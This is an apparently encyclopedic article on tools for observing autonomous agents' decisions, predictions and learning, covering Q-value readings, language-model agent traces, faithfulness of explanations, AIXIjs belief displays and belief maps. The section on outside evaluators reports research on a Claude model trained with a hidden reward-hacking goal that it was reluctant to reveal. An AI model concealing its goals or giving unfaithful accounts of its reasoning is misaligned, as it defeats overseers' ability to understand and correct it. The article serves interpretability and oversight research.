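# Introspection interfaces: tools for observing an autonomous agent's decisions, predictions and learning

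## What an introspection interface shows

An introspection interface is a display or query tool that lets people see what an autonomous agent is deciding, what results it expects and what it has learned. An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives the result. Examples include a program that learns a video game from the pixels on the screen and a language model that edits code through a command line. The interface may be a chart of the agent's estimates, a searchable log of its commands, or software that translates the numbers inside a neural network into sentences. "Introspection" refers to people looking into the agent and does not imply that the agent is self-aware.

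Some early expert systems, which drew conclusions from hand-written rules, could show the reasoning behind an answer step by step. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) argued that agents acting over long periods needed to do more. They wanted an agent to list the alternatives it had considered, explain its choice, describe what it expected from each alternative, and explain afterwards where events had departed from the plan. This requires the agent to record its decisions as it makes them. They knew of no system at the time that met all their criteria.

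Three terms cover most of what later tools display. A decision reading shows the action the agent is choosing and its alternatives. A prediction reading shows the results the agent expects from an action. A learning record is a series of measurements of what the agent has learned and how its behaviour has changed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead separates explanations of single actions, of the training that led to a behaviour, and of long-term behaviour. A different 2025 survey with the same main title finds no consensus on any scheme for dividing them.

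### The loop of a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. The state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search, wait or recharge, and the reward is 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

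The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps ahead adds about 0.39 to the return. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions; formally, it gives the probability of each action in each state. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions after that. In Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, the agent begins with arbitrary Q-values and corrects one of them after every step:

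Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. The expression in brackets is the error, and the learning rate α is the share of the error that the agent corrects in each update.

Suppose an agent at a junction values left at 4.2 and right at 3.9. It goes left, receives a reward of 1, and values the next state at 5, which is its highest Q-value there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1:

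- target: 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5
- error: 5.5 − 4.2 = 1.3
- new value of left: 4.2 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 4.33

The decision reading consists of the values 4.2 for left and 3.9 for right, along with the choice of left. It shows that the choice was fairly close. The 4.2 by itself is a prediction reading, the return the agent expected from going left. The 5 is the same kind of prediction, made one step later. The learning record includes the error of 1.3 and the change from 4.2 to 4.33, but only if someone stored them, because the update overwrites the old value. The value of right stays at 3.9, however wrong it may be, because the agent has learned nothing about it.

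A Q-value is a total of expected reward, so a value of 4.2 doesn't show whether the agent expects one large reward late or several small ones soon. Belief maps address this by recording the states a learner expects to visit. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) made an earlier attempt in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. Their method derives a policy from a user's question about a different course of action, then contrasts the expected consequences of that policy with those of the agent's own. In a small pilot survey, users tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of single actions.

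Decisions are harder to interpret while an agent is learning, because learners often act at random to explore. DQN, a Q-learning program that uses a neural network to play Atari games from the screen, does this constantly at first. In the training set-up used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million steps. An interface has to show how the agent chose each action as well as its Q-values, because explaining every early move by the highest Q-value would be wrong in many cases.

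### The loop of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, such as a shell command. The software runs each requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model writes a final reply.

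A trace is the ordered record of one such run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, write that each step of a trace contains the model's reasoning, its proposed action, the action taken, and the resulting observation. They argue that many failures are visible only in the trace. An agent that misreads an instruction in its first step may show no sign of the error until it enters an endless loop much later, and runs that fix a reported software fault often exceed 40 steps. For the same reason, *From Features to Actions* (2026) treats the full trajectory of states, actions and observations as the thing to explain, whereas older methods explained one output at a time.

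The decision reading comes from the tool call and the reasoning text before it. It gives less information than the pair 4.2 and 3.9, because the trace records the command the model issued but includes alternatives only if the model wrote about them. The reasoning text may also be incomplete. In the example log that Bolin prints, the reasoning entry contains only a short summary and an encrypted block. When a conversation grows too long, Codex also replaces its history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, so a person reading the log can no longer see everything the model is working from.

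An agent usually has to be asked for its predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent attaches a number from 0 to 100 to every action, meant as the probability that the whole task will succeed given the history so far. It predicts final success because several different actions may be acceptable at any one step. If the number is missing or malformed, the software records a neutral 0.5, so a 50 on the screen could mean that the agent predicted even odds or that it gave no usable number.

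A learning record is harder to fit into this loop. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during a run, so nothing corresponds to the move from 4.2 to 4.33. Instead, text accumulates in the prompt and in any memory files. To record learning in the stricter sense, people have to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at different points in training.

### Four sources of a reading

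Some readings are variables that the agent computes with. A Q-value is the clearest example, because the code that picks the action uses the same number that the interface displays. Activations, the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input, are also such variables, but people cannot read them directly, and translating them introduces errors. Natural language autoencoders are one attempt to translate activations into text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against trusting any component merely because it looks readable. Researchers had treated attention weights, which set how heavily a language model draws on each part of its input, as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on this practice.

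Other readings, such as the score per game or the average Q-value, are recorded during training, but the agent does not use them when it acts. They show trends well but reveal little about single decisions. A developer who did not log them has to train the agent again to get them.

A reading can also be a reconstruction that another model makes afterwards. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a framework that writes explanations from the log alone, so it can be used with almost any agent but has no access to whatever the log left out. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates what agents in simple grid worlds believed, both from their reports and from their internal representations, and infers from their behaviour how they valued their actions. The results suggest that some agents fail while holding the information they need, because they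 translate it badly into action. The paper notes that the measurements alone do not identify the cause of any particular failure.

Lastly, an introspection interface can show the agent's own account, which includes its reasoning text, stated confidence and answers to questions. This account is easy to collect and read, but researchers disagree about how far to believe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-reports can emerge from training on a decision task alone, and that in such models the mechanism behind the reports appears to be in the same place as the preferences behind the choices. The setting was simple, with linear preferences and a single model family. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), by contrast, found that in the tests it examined, a simple linear classifier that saw only the encoded input did as well as the model's own reports. A correct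 self-report therefore need not come from any special access to the model's own workings.

### Faithful readings and mistaken agents

A reading is faithful when it correctly shows what produced the agent's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A reading can be both faithful and plausible even when the agent is wrong about the world.

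The 4.2 in the worked example is faithful because it drove the choice of left, but going left may not actually yield 4.2. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran trained DQN agents and compared their Q-values with the total discounted rewards they obtained. The Q-values were too high in all 49 Atari games, by varying amounts. The cause is the maximum in the update rule. If all actions in a state are worth the same and the estimates err at random between −1 and 1, the highest of m estimates exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is a third of a point for two actions and 0.82 for ten. The target then passes this excess back to earlier states. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose sharply while the scores fell. A display of those Q-values would have been faithful, but it would have badly misled anyone who took them as forecasts of the score.

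Language-model agents can be overconfident too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their probability of success and found that some predicted 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. These figures show that the forecasts are bad, but not whether the stated probability reflects anything the agent uses to choose its actions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly separates the validity of a reasoning trace from its faithfulness, since a model may have relied on exactly the steps it wrote down even if those steps are wrong.

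The opposite case is a correct answer with an unfaithful explanation. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude to add 36 and 59. Claude answered 95 and, when asked how, described the school method of carrying the 1. But when the researchers traced its activations, they found one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do them separately. A reader would have had no reason to doubt Claude's explanation. However, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tool.

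In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language-model agents play simulated poker and checked separately whether their stated decisions followed from their stated reasoning and whether they carried those decisions out. The agents almost always did what they said they would, with a mismatch of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Their stated decisions followed less reliably from their stated reasoning. When Wang's software extracted decisions from free text instead of an explicit tag, the apparent mismatch rose to 22–26%, mostly because of parsing errors, which shows that a faulty interface can make an agent look unfaithful.

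Testing an explanation for faithfulness is difficult. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether it looks right, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring whether an explanation helps users perform better. In their hypothetical example, a tool highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the model's errors, even though none of the highlights showed what the model used.

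Changing part of an agent's reasoning and watching the result gives stronger evidence than observation alone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that turn images into movements, gives the example of a driving model that writes down a plan before it steers. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" and the car still keeps its lane, the written plan was not controlling the steering. In a similar test, Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal concept of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

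Many tests are less direct. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on differing assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, and propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

### Who uses the readings

Developers use introspection interfaces for debugging. They can check a doubtful reading by logging more data, rerunning the agent or changing its code. For example, a comparison of Q-values with actual returns pointed to a problem with the maximum in the update rule. Van Hasselt and colleagues then had one copy of the network choose the best next action and an older copy estimate its value. The estimates came much closer to the real returns, and the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's.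 Huo and colleagues observe that commercial tools for language-model agents already display traces, but that developers rarely turn what they notice there into automated tests.

Operators supervise an agent while it works and must decide whether to let it continue. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Sundar (2026) argues that as agents become more autonomous, users need less routine interaction with them and more explanation of what they are doing and how uncertain they are. He would let users choose which explanations to see and when. Operators rarely have time to test what the interface shows, so a plausible but unfaithful reading is more dangerous for them than for developers.

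Outside evaluators examine an agent that somebody else built, and may have reason to doubt both the agent's account and the builder's. Their findings depend heavily on their access. In one experiment that Anthropic describes, researchers studied a version of Claude trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that score its answers. Claude was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers had access to the model's internals and found signs of the goal in its activations. An evaluator who receives only a log like the one from Codex would see the commands, their outputs and a summary of the reasoning, but not the activations.

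## AIXIjs: displaying a Bayesian agent's beliefs

AIXIjs is a browser demonstration in which a simulated robot searches a small maze for a reward dispenser, while a map shows where the robot believes the dispenser to be. Aslanides (2016) describes the software and his experiments with it in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis at the Australian National University. The main agents are Bayesian, meaning that they assign a probability to each hypothesis in a list of hypotheses about the world and revise these probabilities after every observation. The name comes from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and which no computer can run exactly. AIXIjs replaces that infinite list of environments with one short enough to compute in a browser and draw on a grid. The map shows a separate probability for each place, whereas a Q-value combines everything the agent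 expects into one number.

### The maze and the controls

The standard maze is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. At each step the agent moves one tile in any of four directions or stays where it is. It then observes which neighbouring tiles are walls and receives a reward. The agent loses 1 point for an ordinary step and more for walking into a wall. One tile holds the dispenser, which gives 100 points with a fixed probability, 75% in most experiments. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can be sure of finding it only by receiving the 100 points, and a visit without them doesn't rule the tile out.

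The user chooses a demonstration, sets parameters such as the size of the maze and the depth of planning, and clicks Run. As the simulation runs, three plots track average reward per step, cumulative information gain, and the share of the maze that the agent has explored. When the run ends or the user stops it, the user can replay any part. On the map, walls are dark grey, and darker green marks tiles that the agent thinks are more likely to hold the dispenser. An orange disc marks the dispenser's true location, which the agent cannot see. Viewers can compare the agent's beliefs with the true location only because the world is simulated.

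AIXIjs can play back a run because it keeps a complete record. In the main loop that Aslanides published with *AIXIjs*, the software logs the agent, the maze, the last action and the last observation at every step, before the agent chooses again. Every earlier set of beliefs therefore stays available, whereas a Q-learning update overwrites the old estimate. This is practical at this scale, since a run of 200 steps takes about ten seconds on a desktop computer, and roughly half that with the visualisations turned off.

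### One cycle of the agent

Each cycle starts with planning. In the standard set-up, the agent simulates 600 possible futures, each up to six steps long. It generates each imagined observation from a hypothesis drawn at random in proportion to its probability. It also updates its beliefs during the simulation, so a plan can take account of what the agent would learn by following it, and restores its real beliefs afterwards. The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, favours action sequences that have scored well so far and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. After all the simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value.

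The maze then returns an observation, e, made up of the wall signals and the reward. The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance which that hypothesis gave to e, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

w(ν) ← w(ν) × ν(e) / ξ(e)

Here ν is a hypothesis, w(ν) is its probability, and ν(e) is the probability of the observation e under that hypothesis. The divisor ξ(e) is the agent's overall forecast of e, the average of the ν(e) values weighted by w. The map displays the updated values of w for that step.

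In the simpler of the software's two main models, each hypothesis places the dispenser on a different tile. The agent knows the maze layout, the payout probability, and that there is only one dispenser. A viewer can therefore multiply the belief shown for a tile on the map by the payout probability to get the agent's predicted chance of a reward on entering that tile.

### Entropy and information gain

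Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is, in bits:

Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

It is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability and highest when all hypotheses are equally likely. Information gain is the entropy before an observation minus the entropy after it:

IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a theoretical work on the same family of agents, uses the same definition.

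If the dispenser is equally likely to be on any of four tiles, the entropy of the agent's belief about its location is 2 bits. If the dispenser gives a reward half the time, the agent predicts a reward with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 when it enters one of those tiles.

The chance of receiving no reward is 1/2 under the hypothesis for that tile and 1 under each of the other three. If no reward comes, the weights before rescaling are 1/8 for the visited tile and 1/4 for each of the others, which add up to 7/8.

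| | Chance of this outcome | Belief in visited tile | Belief in each other tile | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | – | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | – |
| No reward | 7/8 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The agent learns very little from a visit without a reward, because a working dispenser would also give nothing half the time. A reward shows that the tile holds the dispenser, since no other tile could have produced it. On average, a visit gives the agent about 0.29 bits of information. The experiments use a reward probability of 75%, which makes each failure stronger evidence against a tile, and Aslanides notes that four in a row rule it out with over 99% confidence.

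The cumulative plot adds up these gains, so its height equals the starting entropy minus the current entropy. The curve falls when an accurate observation makes the agent less certain, so a dip doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. If the agent in the example had visited each of the other three tiles three times without a reward, its belief in the last tile would be 8/11. One unrewarded visit there would lower that belief to 4/7 and raise the entropy from 1.28 to 1.66 bits. Aslanides treats zero as the lowest possible gain when he scales the planner's estimates, but this holds only on average.

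### Separate counts for each tile

The location model makes the agent's task rather artificial, since the agent knows the maze in advance and stops learning as soon as it finds the dispenser. A second model drops both assumptions. It gives each tile its own set of counts for four possibilities: empty, wall, dispenser or trap, a trap being a tile that the agent can never leave. A single sighting of a wall settles that tile for good. Once the agent has seen that a tile is not a wall, the model starts it with one count for "empty" and one for "dispenser", and each unrewarded visit adds one to "empty". After n such visits to an empty tile, the probability that it is empty is

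(n + 1) / (n + 2)

This probability is 1/2 before the first visit, 2/3 after one and 11/12 after ten, and it never reaches 1. The counts also let the agent estimate how often a dispenser gives a reward, because the model represents an unreliable dispenser as a mixture of an empty tile and a dispenser that always gives one.

The map for this model shows the maze as the agent discovers it. Unknown tiles are white, known walls are pale blue, and tiles that the agent has seen from an adjacent tile but not entered are grey. Visited tiles are purple, and a deeper shade means a lower probability of a dispenser.

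Learning about one tile no longer changes the agent's beliefs about whether others hold a dispenser. In the four-tile example, a payout lowers the probabilities for the other three tiles to zero under the location model, but under separate counts they would stay at 1/2 if the agent had seen but not entered those tiles. A reward-seeking agent that uses separate counts sometimes finds the dispenser and walks away to look for another. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), shows a map of the opposite failure in a maze of 20 by 20 tiles. The agent had explored much of the maze but settled at a poor dispenser in the lower part and never found a better one in the upper centre. The map helps a viewer diagnose this by showing which parts of the maze the agent has never examined.

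### Surprise compared with information gain

Surprise measures how improbable an observation was, not necessarily how much the agent learned from it. An observation e to which the agent assigned probability ξ(e) has a surprise of −log₂ ξ(e) bits. In the four-tile example, the agent assigned the reward a probability of 1/8, so its surprise is 3 bits, while the surprise of an unrewarded visit is only 0.19 bits.

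Surprise reflects both the agent's ignorance and the world's randomness. On the first visit in the example, average surprise is 0.54 bits, of which about 0.29 is expected information gain and the other 0.25 comes from the dispenser's unreliability. If the agent has found the dispenser and stays on it, payouts and failures are equally likely. The surprise curve then rises to 1 bit and stays there, even though the agent has stopped learning and its information gain is zero.

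Aslanides tested the difference on three agents that ignore reward and try to acquire knowledge. One maximised information gain, and the other two maximised surprise. The Shannon agent used the formula above, and the Square agent used −ξ(e), which also favours improbable observations but has a fixed upper limit. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", he placed a tile that emits random signals beside the starting position. There were so many possible signals that each was less probable than anything else the agents could expect to see. Both surprise-seeking agents stopped exploring to watch the tile. The information-seeking agent explored the maze normally, because nothing the tile emitted could change its beliefs.

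He then compared the agents in the standard maze, without the noisy tile. The table shows the percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps, as a mean over 50 runs with one standard deviation.

| What the agent maximised | Location model | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Surprise (Square) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Surprise (Shannon) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

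The results under the location model are weak evidence for information gain. None of the three agents explores deliberately after finding the dispenser. The surprise-seekers stay there because it is the only remaining source of randomness in the maze. The information-seeker has nothing more to learn, so it values every action equally and moves at random, which takes it over some new tiles. The wide spread in the results reflects luck in how early the agent found the dispenser in each run.

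With separate counts, the information-seeker always has more to learn and covers nearly the whole maze. Shannon surprise has no upper limit, but the planner needs one to scale its estimates, so Aslanides had to choose an arbitrary limit of 1,000. He suspects that this spoiled the Shannon agent's planning. The Square agent is therefore the fairer comparison, and the information-seeker still leads it by about 12 percentage points, with much less variation between runs.

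*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) later extends the idea by applying information gain to any internal representation an agent learns. It concludes that maximising information gain steers agents towards inputs that are varied but predictable, rather than pure noise. A further correction is needed when the environment changes by itself. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) models a foraging agent whose surroundings can switch between states. Because the last state partly predicts the next, the agent has some idea of what comes next even when its feedback is worthless. The paper therefore measures information gain against a case in which the feedback is pure chance. The problem does not arise in AIXIjs, because its dispensers never move.

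### Why the belief map is faithful

The map shows the agent's actual beliefs. Its shades of green are set by the same probabilities that the agent updates with Bayes' rule and the planner uses to sample imagined worlds, so they don't have to be translated or estimated afterwards. Changing these probabilities would change both the map and the agent's plans.

The information plot for the second model calls for more caution, because it measures the agent's total uncertainty only roughly. Computing the exact entropy of all the tiles together would be too slow, so the software takes each tile's probability of holding a dispenser, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the result. This leaves out uncertainty about walls and traps, and the rescaling hides how likely a dispenser is overall. For example, two tiles at 50% each give 1 bit, and so do two tiles at 10%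 each. The information-seeking agent maximises this same quantity, so the plot still shows its goal correctly.

A display can faithfully show beliefs that are badly wrong, and a Bayesian agent may never correct them. In one experiment, Aslanides gave an agent a strong initial belief that the tiles around it were traps, although the maze contained none. The agent would lose 5 points at every step forever if trapped but only 1 by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run and never gathered the evidence that would have corrected this belief. A user could see at once from a map of the agent's beliefs why it was not moving, but not from a plot of its poor rewards.

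But beliefs alone do not determine an agent's decisions. In one of the thesis's examples, the information-seeking agent reaches the dispenser at step 72 and moves on, while a reward-seeking agent with the same beliefs might have stayed. Another agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true. To understand that agent's actions, the user needs to know which hypothesis it picked.

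AIXIjs also reveals little about any agent's decisions, since it shows the chosen move but not the values of the alternatives. Aslanides writes that planning is "often like a black box" and lists a picture of the search tree among the things still to build. Such a picture would help with one of his own results. Under the location model, both surprise-seeking agents collected more reward than the agent designed to maximise reward, although in theory no agent with the same beliefs should have a higher expected reward. The agents differed by a single line of code. Aslanides gave the reward-seeker's planner 2,000 simulated futures instead of 600, obtained a similar result, and considered a bug unlikely. The clear view of the agent's beliefs did not settle that question, nor did it settle which model suits the reward-seeker, on which the two publications disagree. The thesis reports that the reward-seeker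 earns less with separate counts, because it starts out knowing less, whereas Aslanides and colleagues report that it does significantly better, because it has more reason to explore.

### What keeps the approach small

The agent can only weigh hypotheses that someone has listed, and the list grows very quickly as more of the maze is left unknown. If each tile of a 6 by 6 grid may be either empty or a wall, there are 2³⁶ possible mazes, or about 70 billion, more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. The list also grows with the number of dispensers, from 60 hypotheses for one dispenser to 34,220 for three in a maze with 60 open tiles. A model that keeps separate counts for each tile doesn't need such a list, but Aslanides had to design it by hand for this kind of maze, and he notes that such models do not carry over to new environments.

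Planning also takes a lot of computation. The agents in AIXIjs work out each move from scratch, whereas a trained neural network stores its policy and can produce an action directly. With 600 simulated futures, six steps, 100 hypotheses and five actions, each move takes on the order of 1.8 million operations in the worst case. The information-seeking agent must also compute an entropy over every hypothesis at each imagined step, which multiplies this by 100. Planning takes well over 99% of the running time. Much of this time is wasted because the planner does not represent location, so it cannot detect that a step left followed by a step right returns the agent to where it began. Looking further ahead requires exponentially more simulated futures.

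AIXIjs has therefore remained a tool for teaching and small experiments. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) extended it to study different ways of discounting future reward. Newer software such as pymdp, a library for Bayesian agents, also represents beliefs explicitly. One of its planners projects beliefs forward without revising them after imagined observations, while a more complex one revises them, as AIXIjs does.

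Most modern agents are neural networks, which have no list of hypotheses to display. A network may well encode something like a belief about where a reward lies, but no variable in its code is labeled as one, so researchers have to search its activations for it. This is hard even in worlds as small as these mazes. *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of a gridworld agent* treats the mechanisms and representations of such a network as matters for experiment, and leaves open how to measure its goals.

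## Belief maps: recording the future a learner expects

A belief map is a table that a reinforcement learner keeps alongside each Q-value, listing the states it expects to visit and the actions it expects to take there. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proposed belief maps in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* because many futures can add up to the same Q-value. The agent updates the map from the same experience it uses to update its Q-values. A belief map shows where the agent expects to go, unlike the map in AIXIjs, which shows where the agent thinks a dispenser is now. Such displays are fairly rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcome, fewer than for any other way of explaining actions.

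### Two routes with the same value

Yau and colleagues base their argument on a short chain of decisions in which two routes from the same state each have a value of 2. In one such chain, the agent can only go forward from the start to a junction. There it can turn left into room A or right into room B, and leaving either room gives a reward of 2. No other step gives a reward, and the discount factor is 1.

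After enough training, the Q-values of going forward, turning left, turning right and leaving either room are all 2. These values are the same for an agent that always turns left and one that always turns right, so no calculation on them can recover the expected route. Yau and colleagues conclude that the agent has to record the missing information during training.

### How the agent fills in the map

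The belief map H(s, a) has one entry for every pair of a state and an action. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to reach that pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The agent updates the map whenever it updates the Q-value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

The upper line is the ordinary Q-learning update, where a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. In the lower line, 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the state-action pair the agent has just visited and zeros elsewhere. The lower update has the same form as the upper one but adds up visits instead of rewards.

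Now let R be a reward map, which lists the reward for every state and action. The belief map is consistent with the Q-value if multiplying the two maps entry by entry, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, u] × R(x, u)

The sum runs over every state x and action u. The table applies this to the first step of the chain, for an agent that turns left and one that turns right.

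| State and action | Reward | Expected visits, left-turning agent | Expected visits, right-turning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, forward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Junction, left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Junction, right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Room A, leave | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Room B, leave | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of reward × visits | | 2 | 2 |

Both agents have a Q-value of 2, but their belief maps differ.

The proof of consistency is by induction on the updates. Before training, every Q-value and every map entry is zero, so the condition holds. Suppose it holds for all pairs just before some update. The new map for the pair (s, a) is

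(1 − α) H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) ]

Multiply each table in this expression by the reward map and add up the entries. By assumption, H(s, a) turns into Q(s, a) and H(s′, a\*) turns into Q(s′, a\*). The table 1(s, a) turns into R(s, a), which is the reward r that the agent has just received. The result is

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a\*) ]

This is exactly the new Q-value. The update leaves all other pairs alone, so the condition still holds for every pair.

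The condition therefore holds throughout training, even while the Q-values are badly wrong. The proof assumes that the Q-values and the maps start at zero and that the state and action determine the reward. If the same action in the same state sometimes gives a reward of 0 and sometimes 4, the Q-value depends on the rewards the agent happened to receive, and a fixed reward map won't reproduce it exactly.

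Consistency alone does not show that a map is right. In the chain, a map with half a visit to each room would also give 2. We have reason to trust the agent's own map because it comes from the same sequence of experiences as the Q-value.

A belief map is a form of the successor representation, which records the expected discounted visits to each state. Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the same identity between Q-values and expected visits multiplied by rewards. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that the original purpose was to estimate values quickly, since an agent can reuse its record of visits when the rewards change. Yau and colleagues instead show the record to people as an explanation.

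### Why the guarantee fails for deep networks

Belief maps take a lot of memory. The standard taxi problem, in which a taxi fetches a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid, has 500 states and 6 actions. An agent needs 3,000 Q-values for it, but a full set of belief maps has 9 million entries.

A neural network can approximate the maps, as DQN does for Q-values, but the proof then no longer applies because it relies on each update changing only one pair. A training step changes the network's estimates for many states, and the network for the maps may not change in the same way as the network for the values. Networks also usually start with random weights, so their initial outputs are not zero. A developer can still multiply an approximate map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-value. A large gap means that the map doesn't account for the value, but a small gap is only weak evidence that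 the map is right.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tried the method on three standard problems. In blackjack, the map shows the hands the player expects to hold. One poorly trained agent's map showed that the agent expected to go bust. A low Q-value would have shown only that the agent expected to lose, whether by going bust or because the dealer had a better hand.

In cartpole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and the map shows the positions and movements the agent expects. The maps from deep networks were fuzzier than those from tables. In the taxi problem, coloured squares show where the taxi expects to drive. Subtracting one action's map from another's gives a contrastive map, which shows how the expected routes differ.

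These experiments illustrate the method more than they test it. One conference reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* could not see the bias the paper reported in a taxi agent, and wanted examples of a map revealing something surprising. Another suggested building an agent with a known intention and comparing its behaviour with its map, or using a map to change an agent's behaviour. Changing the map itself would not work as a test, because the agent chooses actions by their Q-values and does not use the map. In AIXIjs, by contrast, the planner uses the displayed beliefs.

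### Whether explanation can wait until after training

The abstract of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* describes general methods for explaining intended outcomes after training as "impossible" in traditional reinforcement learning, which is too strong. The chain shows that Q-values alone do not always reveal the expected route, and it depends on a tie. If room B gave a reward of 3, anyone who knew the layout could find the route by following the highest Q-values from the start. One reviewer read the proof as a single counterexample, and asked what the method offers beyond running the trained agent in a simulator and recording the states it visits.

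A simulator would resolve even the tied case if it included the agent's rule for breaking ties. Van der Waa and colleagues had already built explanations this way. Their method simulates the policy in a model of the environment, then translates the simulated states into descriptions such as "next to a trap". If developers have no such model, they can learn one separately. When outcomes are random, the method can follow the most likely one at each step, though this hides less likely results that may matter more.

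Some methods need even less access. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate an agent's intentions from observed states and actions, without seeing its code or reward function. The user has to propose goals the agent might have and choose how to describe its states, so the explanation depends on those choices.

These methods, however, estimate what the agent will do, whereas a belief map records what the agent had learned to expect when it last updated a value. The two can differ even in the small chain. Suppose that room B gives a reward of 3, but the agent has so far only turned left. Its value for going forward is 2, and the map for that step leads to room A. It then starts some practice runs at the junction and learns that turning right is worth 3. Until it updates the first step again, the value there is still 2,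 and the map correctly explains that value by leading to room A. A simulation from the start would end in room B, which is where the agent would now go.

The simulation is more useful to an operator who wants to know where a taxi is going, while a belief map is more useful to a developer who wants to know why a value estimate is wrong. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes a related distinction between explaining the outcomes of an agent's behaviour and explaining estimates of those outcomes.

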